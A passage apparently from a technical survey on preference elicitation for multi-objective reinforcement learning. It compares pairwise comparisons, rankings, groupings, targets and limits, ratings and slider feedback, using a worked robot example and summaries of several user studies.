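Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had people rank four to nine outputs for each prompt and trained a reward model on all the pairs, up to 36 per prompt. Shuffling the pairs into the dataset as separate examples makes the model overfit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the developers averaged the pairs from each prompt into a single update.

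Splitting a ranking into all its pairs can still lead to the right utilities. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves that this approach and the full Plackett-Luce model both learn a good policy, although the full model is more precise with a lot of data.

Using only successive pairs is riskier. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove that under Plackett-Luce this method gives the wrong utilities even with unlimited rankings, unless all the options are equally good. For example, when the owner ranks B, C and A, C comes between B and A in the correct order, so B and A are neighbours only when the owner has made a mistake. B beats A in 81% of those rankings, but it would win 88% of direct comparisons, so the system underestimates the gap between them. In tests with 5,000 rankings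 of ten kinds of sushi, successive pairs also gave worse estimates than all pairs.

Zintgraf and colleagues use successive pairs, but this may do little harm in their setting. The proof concerns large numbers of rankings, but they collect a single growing list from one user, and their Gaussian process model assumes a different kind of error. For the robot, the three successive pairs still give B a 0.93 probability of being best.

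Groupings have a similar weakness. Khetan and Oh explain that pairs are safe only if they come from a "separator", a policy that the answer places alone, with every other policy either above or below it. The system must also compare the separator with everything below it. The formula for groupings breaks the first rule by using pairs between whole classes, because policies that share a class are not separators. It breaks the second by leaving out the pairs between the single best policy, which is a separator, and C₂. Even the safe method assumes that class sizes are fixed in advance, but users often choose them.

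### What a class leaves open

Two policies in the same class may not be equally good. For an owner whose weight is 0.42 instead of 0.5, the utilities of B, C, D and A are 0.642, 0.632, 0.593 and 0.494. This owner might also call A and D bad, even though D is better than A by 0.10 and worse than C by only 0.04.

If the system takes the shared class to mean "about equal", with the threshold of 0.03 used earlier, it puts w between 0.465 and 0.503, which rules out the owner's true weight of 0.42. If it treats the order of A and D as unknown, the range stays at 0.4 to 0.545, which includes the true weight. The first reading can be tempting because some software supports ties. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes an R package that extends Plackett-Luce to ties of any size, but a user who puts two policies in the same class may not have meant that they are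 tied.

The user also decides where one class ends and the next begins, so the same preferences can produce different ranges for w. An owner with a weight of 0.5 could put A in the good class with C, which would leave w between 0.484 and 0.667. Putting A, C and D together would leave it between 0.4 and 0.667, the same range as the pairwise comparisons.

If people group policies by similar utility, a boundary between classes is evidence of a large utility gap, and converting the classes into pairs discards that evidence. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated this kind of grouping with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar numbers together. It would separate C from A and D, because C's utility is 0.05 above A's, while A's is only 0.025 above D's. But the researchers call their choice somewhat arbitrary, since there is no general agreement on how people form groups. A user might instead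 fill the classes evenly, or call a policy good only if they would accept it. Participants in the same paper's user study liked grouping least.

### Clusters made by the system

Papers also use the word "clustering" when the system, rather than the user, groups similar policies so that the user has fewer to inspect. These clusters contain no information about what the user wants.

In the robot example, clustering the policies by their value vectors gives different groups from the owner's. K-medoids, a common clustering method, picks one policy to represent each cluster and keeps the total distance between policies and their representatives small. With two clusters, it leaves A on its own and groups B, C and D, with C as their representative. The owner had put A and D in one class because both were bad, although they lie at opposite ends of the Pareto front. An owner shown only the representatives,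 A and C, would choose C and never learn about B.

*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) describes each policy by its average returns and, to capture behaviour that the value vectors miss, by the five most important states from 50 runs. A state is important if the choice of action there greatly affects future returns. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for clusters that are compact and well separated in both descriptions. Improving the clusters in one description can worsen them in the other, so the algorithm produces several ways of dividing the policies.

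They compared the new method with k-medoids applied to each description separately, in four simulated environments. The new method's combined score for cluster quality was much higher in one environment (2.45 against 1.75), slightly higher in two, and about equal in the fourth. This score measures how well the clusters fit the data, not whether they help anyone choose, and the researchers list user studies as a critical next step.

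Osika and colleagues looked closely at 12 policies for a motorway driving task and found that clusters based on returns barely matched those based on behaviour. Three fast policies had similar returns, but two overtook flexibly while the third kept well back from the car in front. All three stayed in the same cluster even when the algorithm balanced returns and behaviour. They suggest showing non-technical users one representative policy per cluster, but here that would hide the difference in driving behaviour.

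Mone and colleagues built tools that flag such differences instead. Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, they found two neighbouring policies on the front that behaved differently: one lunged forward while the other stayed upright. With 80 policies for a running robot, the differences between the selected policies were hard to see. This study didn't involve users either.

A system can also shorten the list with a guarantee on what the user might lose. In Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, the shortlist must contain, for every weight vector, a policy whose utility is at least

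(1 − ε) × the best possible utility − δ.

The tolerances ε and δ are chosen in advance. Their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes any it doesn't need. With δ at 0.02, the robot could drop C, because an owner with linear utility would lose at most 0.016 by using the better of B and D instead. Dropping B as well would raise the largest loss to 0.11.

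Kim and colleagues tested the method on language models with several reward functions. Its shortlists generally came closer to the best possible utility than lists of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. But the proven limit on the shortlist's length grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the guarantee covers only weighted sums. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for another family of utility functions, which ranges from the average of the objectives to the value of the worst one. The worst-value function describes the owner who judges a policy by its weaker score.

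## Experiments with people on comparisons, rankings and groups

In the robot example, rankings narrow down the owner's weight much further than the same number of pairwise comparisons. But that calculation leaves out how long each answer takes and whether people like giving it. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the formats with simulated users, then crowd workers, and then traffic experts in Amsterdam.

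### Simulated users

Each simulated user had five objectives and a utility function of the form

u = w₁f₁(v₁) + w₂f₂(v₂) + … + w₅f₅(v₅).

Here vᵢ is the policy's score on objective i, and fᵢ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Some curves rose in steps, as they would for someone who cares mainly about passing certain thresholds, and others were cubic. Each of the 100 runs used new curves and a new Pareto front.

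The simulated users made random errors following the probit model, with σ set to 0.01 in some runs and 0.1 in others. The robot's owner, whose utility for B is 0.05 higher than for C, would mistakenly rank C above B in about one in 5,000 comparisons when σ is 0.01 and in 36% of them when σ is 0.1.

After each question, the researchers recorded the true utility of the policy that the system rated highest. Pairwise comparisons did worst at both error levels, especially the higher one. With them, the system found good policies more slowly and levelled off at a lower utility. Full ranking generally did best, although its lead over groupings and top-k rankings was not significant when errors were large.

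### Crowd workers choosing jobs

For the human test, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced policies with job offers. They generated 50 offers at random, each with a salary, a number of days per week at home and a probation period. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, then looked for a good offer.

The researchers wrote a utility function, described it in simple words as a persona, and asked the workers to choose on that person's behalf rather than by their own preferences. This let the researchers calculate how good each chosen job was.

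Each worker spent one minute on each of three formats, in random order: pairwise comparison, full ranking and grouping. The first question always showed two unattractive offers, so the system had plenty of room to improve.

Workers answered about 15 pairwise comparisons in a minute but only 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions. All three formats reached similar utility, whereas rankings had a clear advantage in the simulation.

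The workers' opinions varied more between formats than their results did. Most found the effort acceptable in every format, though they called ranking too much effort slightly more often. They most often felt that the system understood their preferences when they compared pairs. But when asked which format they would want in a decision-making tool, they put ranking first most often and grouping last.

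Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that people like ranking because it gives them more control and lets them see new options next to earlier ones. The researchers had expected grouping to be the easiest and most popular format, and had no good explanation for its unpopularity. Workers may have disliked having to decide where "good" ends and "bad" begins, which ranking doesn't require.

### Why the simulated advantage disappeared

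The simulation measured progress per question, which favours formats that require a lot in each answer. In the job study, a pairwise answer took about 4 seconds, while a round of ranking or grouping took 6 to 7.5 seconds. A ranking could therefore reveal more per question but no more per minute.

But time can't be the whole explanation. Zintgraf and colleagues describe their human results as utility per step, and the formats were similar on that measure too. Rankings therefore seem to have lost much of their advantage per question.

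One likely reason is how the simulation produced errors. Whenever a new policy joined the list, the program drew a new error for every policy and ranked them all again. The system therefore got repeated, independent measurements of the same preferences, and independent errors tend to cancel out. For example, with σ at 0.06, the robot's owner orders B and C correctly 72% of the time. If the owner ranked them three times with independent errors, the majority would be correct 81% of the time.

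Pairwise comparisons benefited much less, because only the winner of each comparison appeared again. If the system stored every neighbouring pair from every new ranking, it would have 55 pairs after ten rounds, against 10 from pairwise comparisons. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that ranking supplied more comparisons, but argue that this can't fully explain its advantage, because ranking also levelled off at a higher utility. But repeated measurements could also raise the final utility by correcting mistakes that would otherwise stay in the model.

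People rarely rank a whole list from scratch. When a new policy is added, someone who has already ranked B above C will probably keep that order and look for where the new policy fits. The order of B and C then reflects only one judgment, no matter how many rounds it appears in.

The personas may also have caused mistakes that repetition would not correct. If someone answering for the robot's owner reads the owner's weight on speed as 0.7 when it is 0.5, they will prefer A (utility 0.69) to B (0.67) every time. The simulated errors were random, so they could cancel out, but a misread description pushes every answer in the same direction.

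Personas may also hide a benefit of ranking. Seeing several options side by side might help people work out what they want, but a study can't measure this if it assigns participants their preferences.

A further problem with groupings is that the simulation's K-means algorithm had a number for each policy's utility, whereas the workers had to decide for themselves which jobs counted as good.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The simulated users had five objectives and the workers had three, and finding a good job among 50 may have been easy with any query format. The job study also left out the linear starting estimate, but this probably doesn't explain the different results, since pairwise comparisons did worst in the simulations even without it.

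### Traffic experts in Amsterdam

In the Amsterdam test, two experts from the city used their own preferences to choose among the 75 traffic-control settings that no other setting dominated. The 11 objectives covered delays and queue lengths for different directions and types of traffic. The researchers left out grouping because it had done poorly in the job study.

The experts had no time limit and stopped when they were satisfied. One started with pairwise comparisons and the other with ranking.

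| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First format | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairwise comparisons | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time on ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare. Ranking also took about half as many questions, but it wasn't consistently faster. Each expert spent longer on whichever format came first, probably because they were still getting used to the tool and the options. In total, they spent 6 minutes 43 seconds on pairwise comparisons and 7 minutes 57 seconds on ranking.

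The two experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise comparisons. If they had the same priorities, this would be evidence that ranking is more reliable, but their priorities may have differed. The researchers had no independent measure of either expert's utility, so they couldn't tell which format led to the better setting.

### Setting targets and limits

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, compared pairwise comparisons and rankings with a format of their own, Active-MoSH. The user sets two values for each objective: a target they would like to reach and a hard limit they refuse to go below. For an objective with limit h and target t, a score of x has this utility:

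- Below h, the option is unacceptable.
- Between h and t, utility is (x − h) / (t − h), which rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at the target.
- Above t, utility rises a quarter as fast and eventually stops rising.

Suppose the robot's owner sets a limit of 0.3 and a target of 0.6 for both speed and energy saving. This rules out A, which saves too little energy, and D, which is too slow. B meets both targets, while C is only a third of the way from the limit to the target on speed. The owner finds B without comparing any policies, but has to know in advance which limits and targets to set.

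Users may not get these numbers right the first time, so the system lets them make changes over several rounds. In each round, it shows a small set of options, and the user moves one target or limit. The system treats the change as a ranking of the options shown, with those closest to the new value at the top, and uses the Plackett-Luce model to update its estimate of the weights. It also updates its estimates of the targets and limits.

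A system that treats a moved limit as a ranking can infer the wrong preference. Suppose the owner raises the minimum speed from 0.3 to 0.5. A and B both satisfy the new limit, and B is closer to it, so the system infers that the owner prefers B to A. But an owner who raised the limit because the robot was too slow might like A best.

A second part of the system looks for good options just outside the user's limits. For example, it might show that a slightly lower limit on one objective would allow a large gain on another. This is meant to reassure users that they haven't missed a better option.

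#### The magazine-cover study

Twenty-one Mechanical Turk workers used four query formats to choose AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for magazine covers. The pictures traded realism against vivid colour, with both scores shown below each picture. As in the job study, the researchers assigned the preferences. A brief for a history journal implied realism of about 90 out of 100 and colour of about 5, while a brief for a teenage science magazine implied realism of about 15 and colour of about 85.

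For pairwise comparisons, workers clicked on one of two pictures. For a full ranking, they typed the numbers of all the pictures in order, and for a partial ranking, only the numbers of the best three. For targets and limits, they moved sliders. They continued with each format until they found a picture they liked.

Afterwards, the workers rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements about each format. Chen and colleagues used only ratings from the workers' second session, to reduce the effect of the formats' novelty. The averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests they come from about 12 people. The table also shows how long each action took.

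| Format | "Takes a lot of mental effort" | Trust that the result is optimal | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2.75 | 3.83 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 3.50 | 11.5 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 4.00 | 16.7 |
| Targets and limits | 3.75 | 4.50 | 9.7 |

Targets and limits took the most mental effort but also earned the most trust. Trust was significantly higher than with full ranking and pairwise comparisons, and the difference from partial ranking was borderline (p = 0.05). Chen and colleagues report that their format also let people express their preferences more fully and find suitable pictures faster.

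The formats fall in the same order for effort and trust, with full ranking lowest on both. People may trust a result more when they have worked harder for it. But the researchers also looked at when people stopped searching as a sign of confidence, and found no significant difference between formats.

The new format had several advantages in this study. It started with targets and limits that the researchers had guessed from the brief, and workers could adjust several of them in the first round. It also showed extra pictures from just outside the limits, which may explain some of the additional trust. Each brief implied particular levels of realism and colour, and the sliders let workers enter those levels almost directly.

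Partial ranking took longer than full ranking, although people had to rank fewer pictures. Chen and colleagues think this is because people first had to decide which pictures to rank. The average times are imprecise, with standard deviations of 14.0 seconds for partial ranking and 12.3 seconds for full ranking, which are larger than most of the averages in the table.

#### Counting effort

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations that accounted for the effort each answer takes. They first assumed that a pairwise comparison takes one unit of effort, changing a target or limit takes two, and a ranking takes one unit for each option shown. After measuring how long answers took in the user study, they reran the simulations with one unit for a pairwise comparison, three for changing a target or limit, four for a full ranking and five for a partial one.

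Numbers based on the measured times would have been slightly different. Changing a target or limit took 3.5 times as long as a pairwise comparison, and partial ranking took 6 times as long. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since workers rated full ranking as the least demanding format even though it took four times as long per action as a pairwise comparison.

They scored each format by dividing the utility of the best option it showed by the best possible utility. The table gives the results with the new costs for two simulated tasks, designing a metal frame and planning radiotherapy. The full version of Active-MoSH includes the search for options outside the limits.

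| Format | Metal frame | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Active-MoSH, full version | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Active-MoSH, basic version | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Full ranking | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Partial ranking | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Neither full ranking nor pairwise comparison was consistently better, and the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty. In the earlier job study, all the formats also reached about the same utility in a minute.

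Active-MoSH's large advantage in radiotherapy is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated users a utility function built from targets and limits, then measured success with the same function. Answers in their format describe such a function directly, while answers in other formats give only indirect evidence about it. The advantage could be much smaller for users with linear utility.

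The simulated users also knew which result was ideal for them and moved their limits towards it. Real users often don't know this, and finding out may be the main reason they need help. In another simulation, the older formats improved when they used Active-MoSH's method for choosing which options to show, but Active-MoSH still did better. This suggests that the question format was responsible for only part of the difference.

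#### A radiotherapy expert

In 2026, Chen and colleagues published a revised version of the paper that includes a test with one medical expert. The expert planned brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body, for three past cases of cervical cancer. The six objectives involved covering the tumour with radiation while sparing the bladder, the rectum and other healthy tissue. The expert had 30 minutes.

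The expert's plans scored 1.11 with targets and limits and between 0.80 and 0.82 with the other formats. The reference was the treatment plan from the original case, so scores could exceed one.

Targets and limits suit this task unusually well because clinicians already think in these terms. They may want radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour but accept no less than 90%, and prefer a bladder dose below 513 centigrays but never accept more than 601. Choosing between two plans meant reading two lists of numbers and checking each against such rules. The test doesn't show whether the format would work as well for someone without established limits. It also involved only one expert, so the result may reflect that person's habits.

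### Comparing groups of behaviours

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method in which users say which of two groups of options is better, instead of sorting options into classes. The software arranges short videos of a robot's behaviour in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The user picks two groups from the chart or accepts a suggested pair, and can move or remove individual videos before answering.

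The system converts each answer into pairs of behaviours, one from each group. It samples as many pairs as there are behaviours in the larger group and includes every behaviour at least once. Groups of four and six give six pairs, out of 24 possible. The researchers tried using all the possible pairs, but the robot often settled on mediocre behaviour that it couldn't improve.

Converting groups into pairs can create false preferences. If the robot's owner compares {A, B} with {C, D}, the average utilities are 0.60 and 0.56, so the owner prefers the first group. The system might then sample the pair A over C, although the owner prefers C. This pair would imply that w is above 0.545, which rules out the true weight of 0.5. Letting users remove videos that don't fit reduces this risk.

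#### A study with ten experts

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. Each used both the group tool and ordinary pairwise comparisons, in an order that varied between participants. After 30 minutes of practice, they gave feedback for seven three-minute rounds with each tool. The system retrained the robot after every round and produced new videos.

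| | Pairwise comparisons | Group comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with the wrong preference | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time and led to a better robot in seven of the ten sessions. Because the sample was small, the researchers do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

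The 86.7% increase in preferences refers to the pairs that the system created, not the judgments that people made. One answer about two groups of eight gives eight pairs. Because these pairs come from a single judgment, the system learns less from them than from eight separate comparisons.

In a simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues where every format supplied the same number of pairs, group comparisons chosen by the system did significantly worse than pairwise comparisons. Group comparisons chosen by the simulated user did somewhat better than pairwise comparisons, though not significantly. The tool's advantage therefore seems to come from producing more pairs and from letting people choose useful comparisons. But the simulated user chose groups using their true rewards, which real users can only estimate from the videos.

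The experts found the group tool more efficient and useful, but harder to use. One called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding", though the same expert's session with the group tool produced the best robot in the study. Nine of the ten felt that the group tool gave them more control, while one thought pairwise comparison was more efficient because it offered only three answers.

This study provides only indirect evidence about eliciting tradeoffs. Participants trained one behaviour rather than choosing from a Pareto front, and the researchers told them what to prefer. Participants were to favour behaviours that moved the robot further to the right, and to consider its height only when two behaviours were roughly tied on distance. They therefore never had to decide how much height was worth giving up for extra distance.

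### Is ranking more effort than comparing pairs?

Crowd workers gave conflicting answers about whether ranking takes more effort than pairwise comparison. In the job study, they were slightly more likely to say that ranking took too much effort. In the magazine study, they rated full ranking as less demanding than pairwise comparison, at 2.25 against 2.75. The magazine study was designed to test targets and limits rather than these two formats, and with so few participants, the half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

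The wording of the questions may also explain the conflict. Zintgraf and colleagues asked about the effort of each query, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether the format as a whole took a lot of mental effort. Choosing between two pictures is easy, but doing it many times may not be. A person could find each ranking harder than each comparison and still prefer a few rankings to many comparisons.

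The magazine task also made ranking unusually easy. The pictures varied on only two scores and the system displayed them in sorted order, so someone looking for a particular balance could find the closest picture and work outwards from it. The job offers, by contrast, had three attributes, the list grew with every round, and workers had only one minute. These conditions would make ranking feel harder, although workers could keep the order they had already made.

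Ranking traffic settings with 11 objectives should be even harder. One Amsterdam expert spent 31 seconds on each ranking question and 8 on each pairwise question, while the other spent 13 and 11 seconds respectively. Both still preferred ranking, so quick answers alone are not a good enough reason to choose a format.

The results are more consistent in suggesting that people will work harder when they can see more of the options or steer the search themselves. The job study's workers liked ranking best even though it seemed slightly harder. Chen and colleagues' participants trusted targets and limits most, despite the mental effort, and most of the robot experts valued the overview and control that group comparisons gave them. People may be less willing to make this effort beyond a short experiment, since fatigue may build up over longer sessions.

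People reacted very differently to the two group formats, but the formats also required different work. In the job study, people had to sort every offer into a class. In the robot study, the software had already grouped similar behaviours, and people only had to choose between two groups and correct any obvious mistakes. Grouping may therefore be more acceptable when the system does most of the sorting, although no study has compared the two versions directly.

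## Asking for a rating or for the strength of a preference

Rankings and groups show which policies a user likes better, but not by how much. Two formats ask about the amount: absolute ratings, which score one policy at a time, and graded comparisons, in which the user says which of two policies is better and how strong the preference is. (Users can also rate the objectives instead of the policies, which is a way of stating the weights directly.)

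### Private scales

Suppose the robot's owner rates policies from 1 to 9 by the formula 1 + 8 × utility. A then gets 5.4, B 6.2, C 5.8 and D 5.2. The system doesn't know the formula, but it might assume that

rating = a + b × utility.

This leaves three unknowns, a, b and w, so three exact ratings are enough. B's rating is 0.8 above A's and 0.4 above C's, and dividing the first gap by the second removes a and b:

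(0.4 − 0.6w) / (0.5w − 0.2) = 0.8 / 0.4

The solution is w = 0.5. All six pairwise comparisons together could only place w between 0.484 and 0.545.

However, most people give whole numbers. Rounding turns the ratings into 5, 6, 6 and 5, which ties B with C. If the system has the owner's formula, it can still identify B as the best policy, because A's 5 puts w below 0.518, D's 5 puts it above 0.456, and B is best throughout that range. If the system can assume only that better policies get higher ratings, w could be anywhere between 0.368 and 0.545, which includes values below 0.4, where C is best.

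A system rarely knows the formula, because each user rates on their own scale. A second owner with the same preferences might avoid extreme scores and use 3 + 4 × utility. The rounded ratings would then be 5, 6, 5 and 5. If the system interpreted them on the first owner's scale, A's 5 would put w below 0.518 and C's 5 would put it above 0.594, so no weight would fit both ratings.

Ratings also contain errors. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses a response model with a series of cut-off points. The user gives rating j when the policy's utility, plus a random error, falls between the cut-offs cⱼ₋₁ and cⱼ:

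P(rating j) = g((cⱼ − u) / σ) − g((cⱼ₋₁ − u) / σ)

g is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic curve, and σ sets the size of the errors. On the first owner's scale, the cut-off between 5 and 6 is at a utility of 0.5625, and the one between 6 and 7 is at 0.6875. With σ at 0.05, B gets a 6 53% of the time, a higher rating 32% and a lower one 15%. If the owner rates both B and C, B scores higher 45% of the time, the two tie 36% of the time, and C scores higher 19% of the time.

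Users with private scales each have their own cut-offs, so ideally the system would learn them for each user. Bıyık fixes them in advance because learning them along with the utility can require a lot of computation.

Ratings let a user say that two policies are both bad, which a comparison can't express. Bıyık applies this to a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. The wearer labels each style of walking, for instance as bad, neutral or good. The system uses the lowest label to learn which styles feel unsafe or uncomfortable, and mostly avoids them in later questions.

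### Scores and comparisons in seven tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people make more mistakes when scoring items or comparing them. They ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher number in each pair.

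To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two successive scores was higher. They counted a tie as half a mistake. Two of the tasks, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so for those they measured error as how often people disagreed with each other.

A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the same seven tasks with some different figures. The table shows the error rates from both papers.

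| Task | Comparisons, 2014 | Scores, 2014 | Comparisons, 2015 | Scores, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
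| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparisons had fewer errors than scores in every task in the first paper and in all but the taglines in the second. The papers disagree most about city distances, where the first also reports a much longer time for scoring, 305 seconds instead of the second's 144. Comparing took 84 seconds. The first paper lists 144 seconds as the time for comparing spelling mistakes, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

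The error rate for distances is harder to determine. Both papers also estimated the distances by combining the scores of five people at a time, and report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between these estimates and the truth. That means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order, which fits the first paper's error rate better than the second's.

Scoring took longer than comparing pairs in every task: 1.4 to 3.6 times as long in the first paper and 1.4 to 2.3 times as long in the second. But these times cover the whole task, and people may have given fewer answers when the items were shown in pairs. In the age task, for example, there were too few pairs to link all ten photographs.

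#### Why comparing was more accurate

Direct comparisons can be more informative than scores, even though anyone who has the scores can work out the order from them and processing data never adds information. Comparisons would have no advantage if people made them by scoring each item in their head and checking which score is higher, because they would then contain the same mistakes as converted scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. For example, someone can often hear which of two piano notes is higher without having any idea of their frequencies.

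Scores also introduce their own errors, because people may become stricter or more generous from one item to the next and rounding produces ties. When the robot's owner rates B and C with σ = 0.05, the order is wrong 19% of the time and the scores tie 36% of the time. Counting half the ties as errors gives an error rate of 37%.

#### When scores give better estimates

Even if comparisons contain fewer mistakes, scores may still give better estimates, because each one can say more. Shah and colleagues worked out the smallest error that any method could guarantee when n answers cover d items evenly and n is large. They assume that a score is the item's true quality plus a normal error with standard deviation σₛ. A comparison follows the probit model, with an error of standard deviation σ꜀ in judging the difference between two items. The average squared error per item is then

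- for scores, exactly σₛ² × d/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × σ꜀² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ꜀² × d/n.

κ is a number between 0 and 1/4. It is very small when the items differ so much that people almost never choose the wrong one. Comparisons then give little information about the size of the differences, because the answer would be the same for a large gap as for an even larger one.

Both errors contain the factor d/n, so which format has the smaller error depends only on the amount of noise, not on the number of questions or items. Comparisons are certain to have the smaller error when (5/κ²) × σ꜀² is less than σₛ², and scores are certain to have it when 0.0008κ × σ꜀² is greater than σₛ².

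The gap between these limits is wide. Even with κ at 1/4, the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and a win for scores only if they have less than a seventieth of the noise. Most real tasks probably fall in between. The 2015 paper leaves finding the exact boundary to future work.

The researchers measured accuracy more directly for three tasks. They repeatedly picked five people from each group, combined their answers and compared the estimates with the truth, after rescaling both to run from −1 to 1. The average squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. Scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes, with an error of 0.350, against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

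#### Facts and preferences

Five of the seven tasks had factual answers, which may make scores look weaker than they are. People need to know the unit to score a distance or a piano note, but an owner can give a policy seven out of ten without knowing any unit. The two tasks closest to preferences, taglines and search results, showed differences of only two to five percentage points. Even those differences are weak evidence about one person's consistency, because two people who disagree about a tagline may both be reporting their tastes correctly.

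Shah and colleagues suggest choosing between the two formats by measuring the noise in each on a few questions with known answers. Questions about preferences have no known answers, so a system would have to repeat some of them and see how often the user's answers change.

Asking each person repeatedly would also show which format gives more stable answers over time, but these experiments couldn't do that because each person could do only one task per experiment. There is some reason to expect ratings to be less stable, since *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that people adjust their internal standards over time. Suppose the robot's owner rates A and D, becomes stricter by one point, and then rates B and C. The ratings are now 5.4 for A, 5.2 for B, 4.8 for C and 5.2 for D, so A appears to be the best policy.

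This change in standards would not affect a comparison, because the owner would judge both policies by the same standard. But if the owner starts to care more about speed, answers in both formats will change. Neither group of researchers measured the size of these effects. A system could check for a change in standards by asking the owner to rate A again at the end.

### Learning from the order of ratings

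A system can avoid misreading a private scale by using only the order of the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues' R4 method does this when it learns a reward function from rated clips of an agent's behaviour. At each training step, it takes one clip from each rating class and ranks them by predicted total reward. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce the squared difference between the predicted ranks and the user's ratings. In the robot example, R4 might draw C from the policies rated 6 and A from those rated 5, and change w if it ranked A above C.

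An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, requires known boundaries between classes. It also pulls the predictions for all clips in a class towards the middle of that class, even if some are much better than others. R4 does neither, and users can add or merge classes as they go.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, R4 accepts exactly the reward functions that put higher-rated clips above lower-rated ones. For an owner who rates the four policies 5, 6, 6 and 5, it would accept any w between 0.368 and 0.545. This avoids the contradiction that the second owner's ratings caused, but loses the extra precision of a known scale.

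Eight people tested the method. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and decided how many classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12 classes, and some people put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned about the same reward in the simulator. Despite this variety, agents trained with R4 learned faster and earned more reward than those trained with the older method. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

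This study didn't include pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people teach a system better with ratings than with comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues did compare R4 with three comparison-based methods in simulation, allowing each the same number of answers. R4 matched or beat them in all six tasks. But the simulated ratings followed the true reward without errors, so they lacked most of what makes human ratings difficult to use.

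The same problem affects a broader comparison by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained agents in ten simulated environments using six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- pairwise comparisons
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of flawed behaviour
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
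- comparisons between two such groups.

No kind of feedback was best everywhere. The two based on descriptions generally led to the best agents, and other kinds often matched or beat pairwise comparisons. When the researchers added errors, the reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy.

A program produced all this feedback. It made the ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal steps, as if every user had the same evenly spaced scale. The results therefore show that algorithms can learn well from ratings when the scale is consistent, but not how consistently people rate. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find out.

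### Showing strength with a slider

A graded comparison also asks for an amount, but the user judges both policies at the same time. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) placed a slider below two videos of a robot. The middle means no preference, and each end means a strong preference for one of the videos. In their model, a user who makes no mistakes sets the slider to

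position = (u₁ − u₂) / (αδ),

but never beyond −1 or 1. δ is the largest difference in utility between any two options, and α, a number between 0 and 1, describes how readily the user moves the slider all the way.

For the robot's owner, the largest difference is 0.125, between B and D. When α is 1, the owner sets the slider to 0.4 for B against C and to 0.8 for B against A. When α is 0.5, those settings are 0.8 and 1.

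#### From an inequality to an equation

When the owner simply chooses B over C, the system learns that 0.5w − 0.2 is greater than zero, so w is above 0.4. A slider position of 0.4 says more:

0.5w − 0.2 = 0.4 × αδ

An equation keeps only the weights that satisfy it. With three objectives, these generally form a line across the triangle of possible weights, rather than the whole region on one side of a line.

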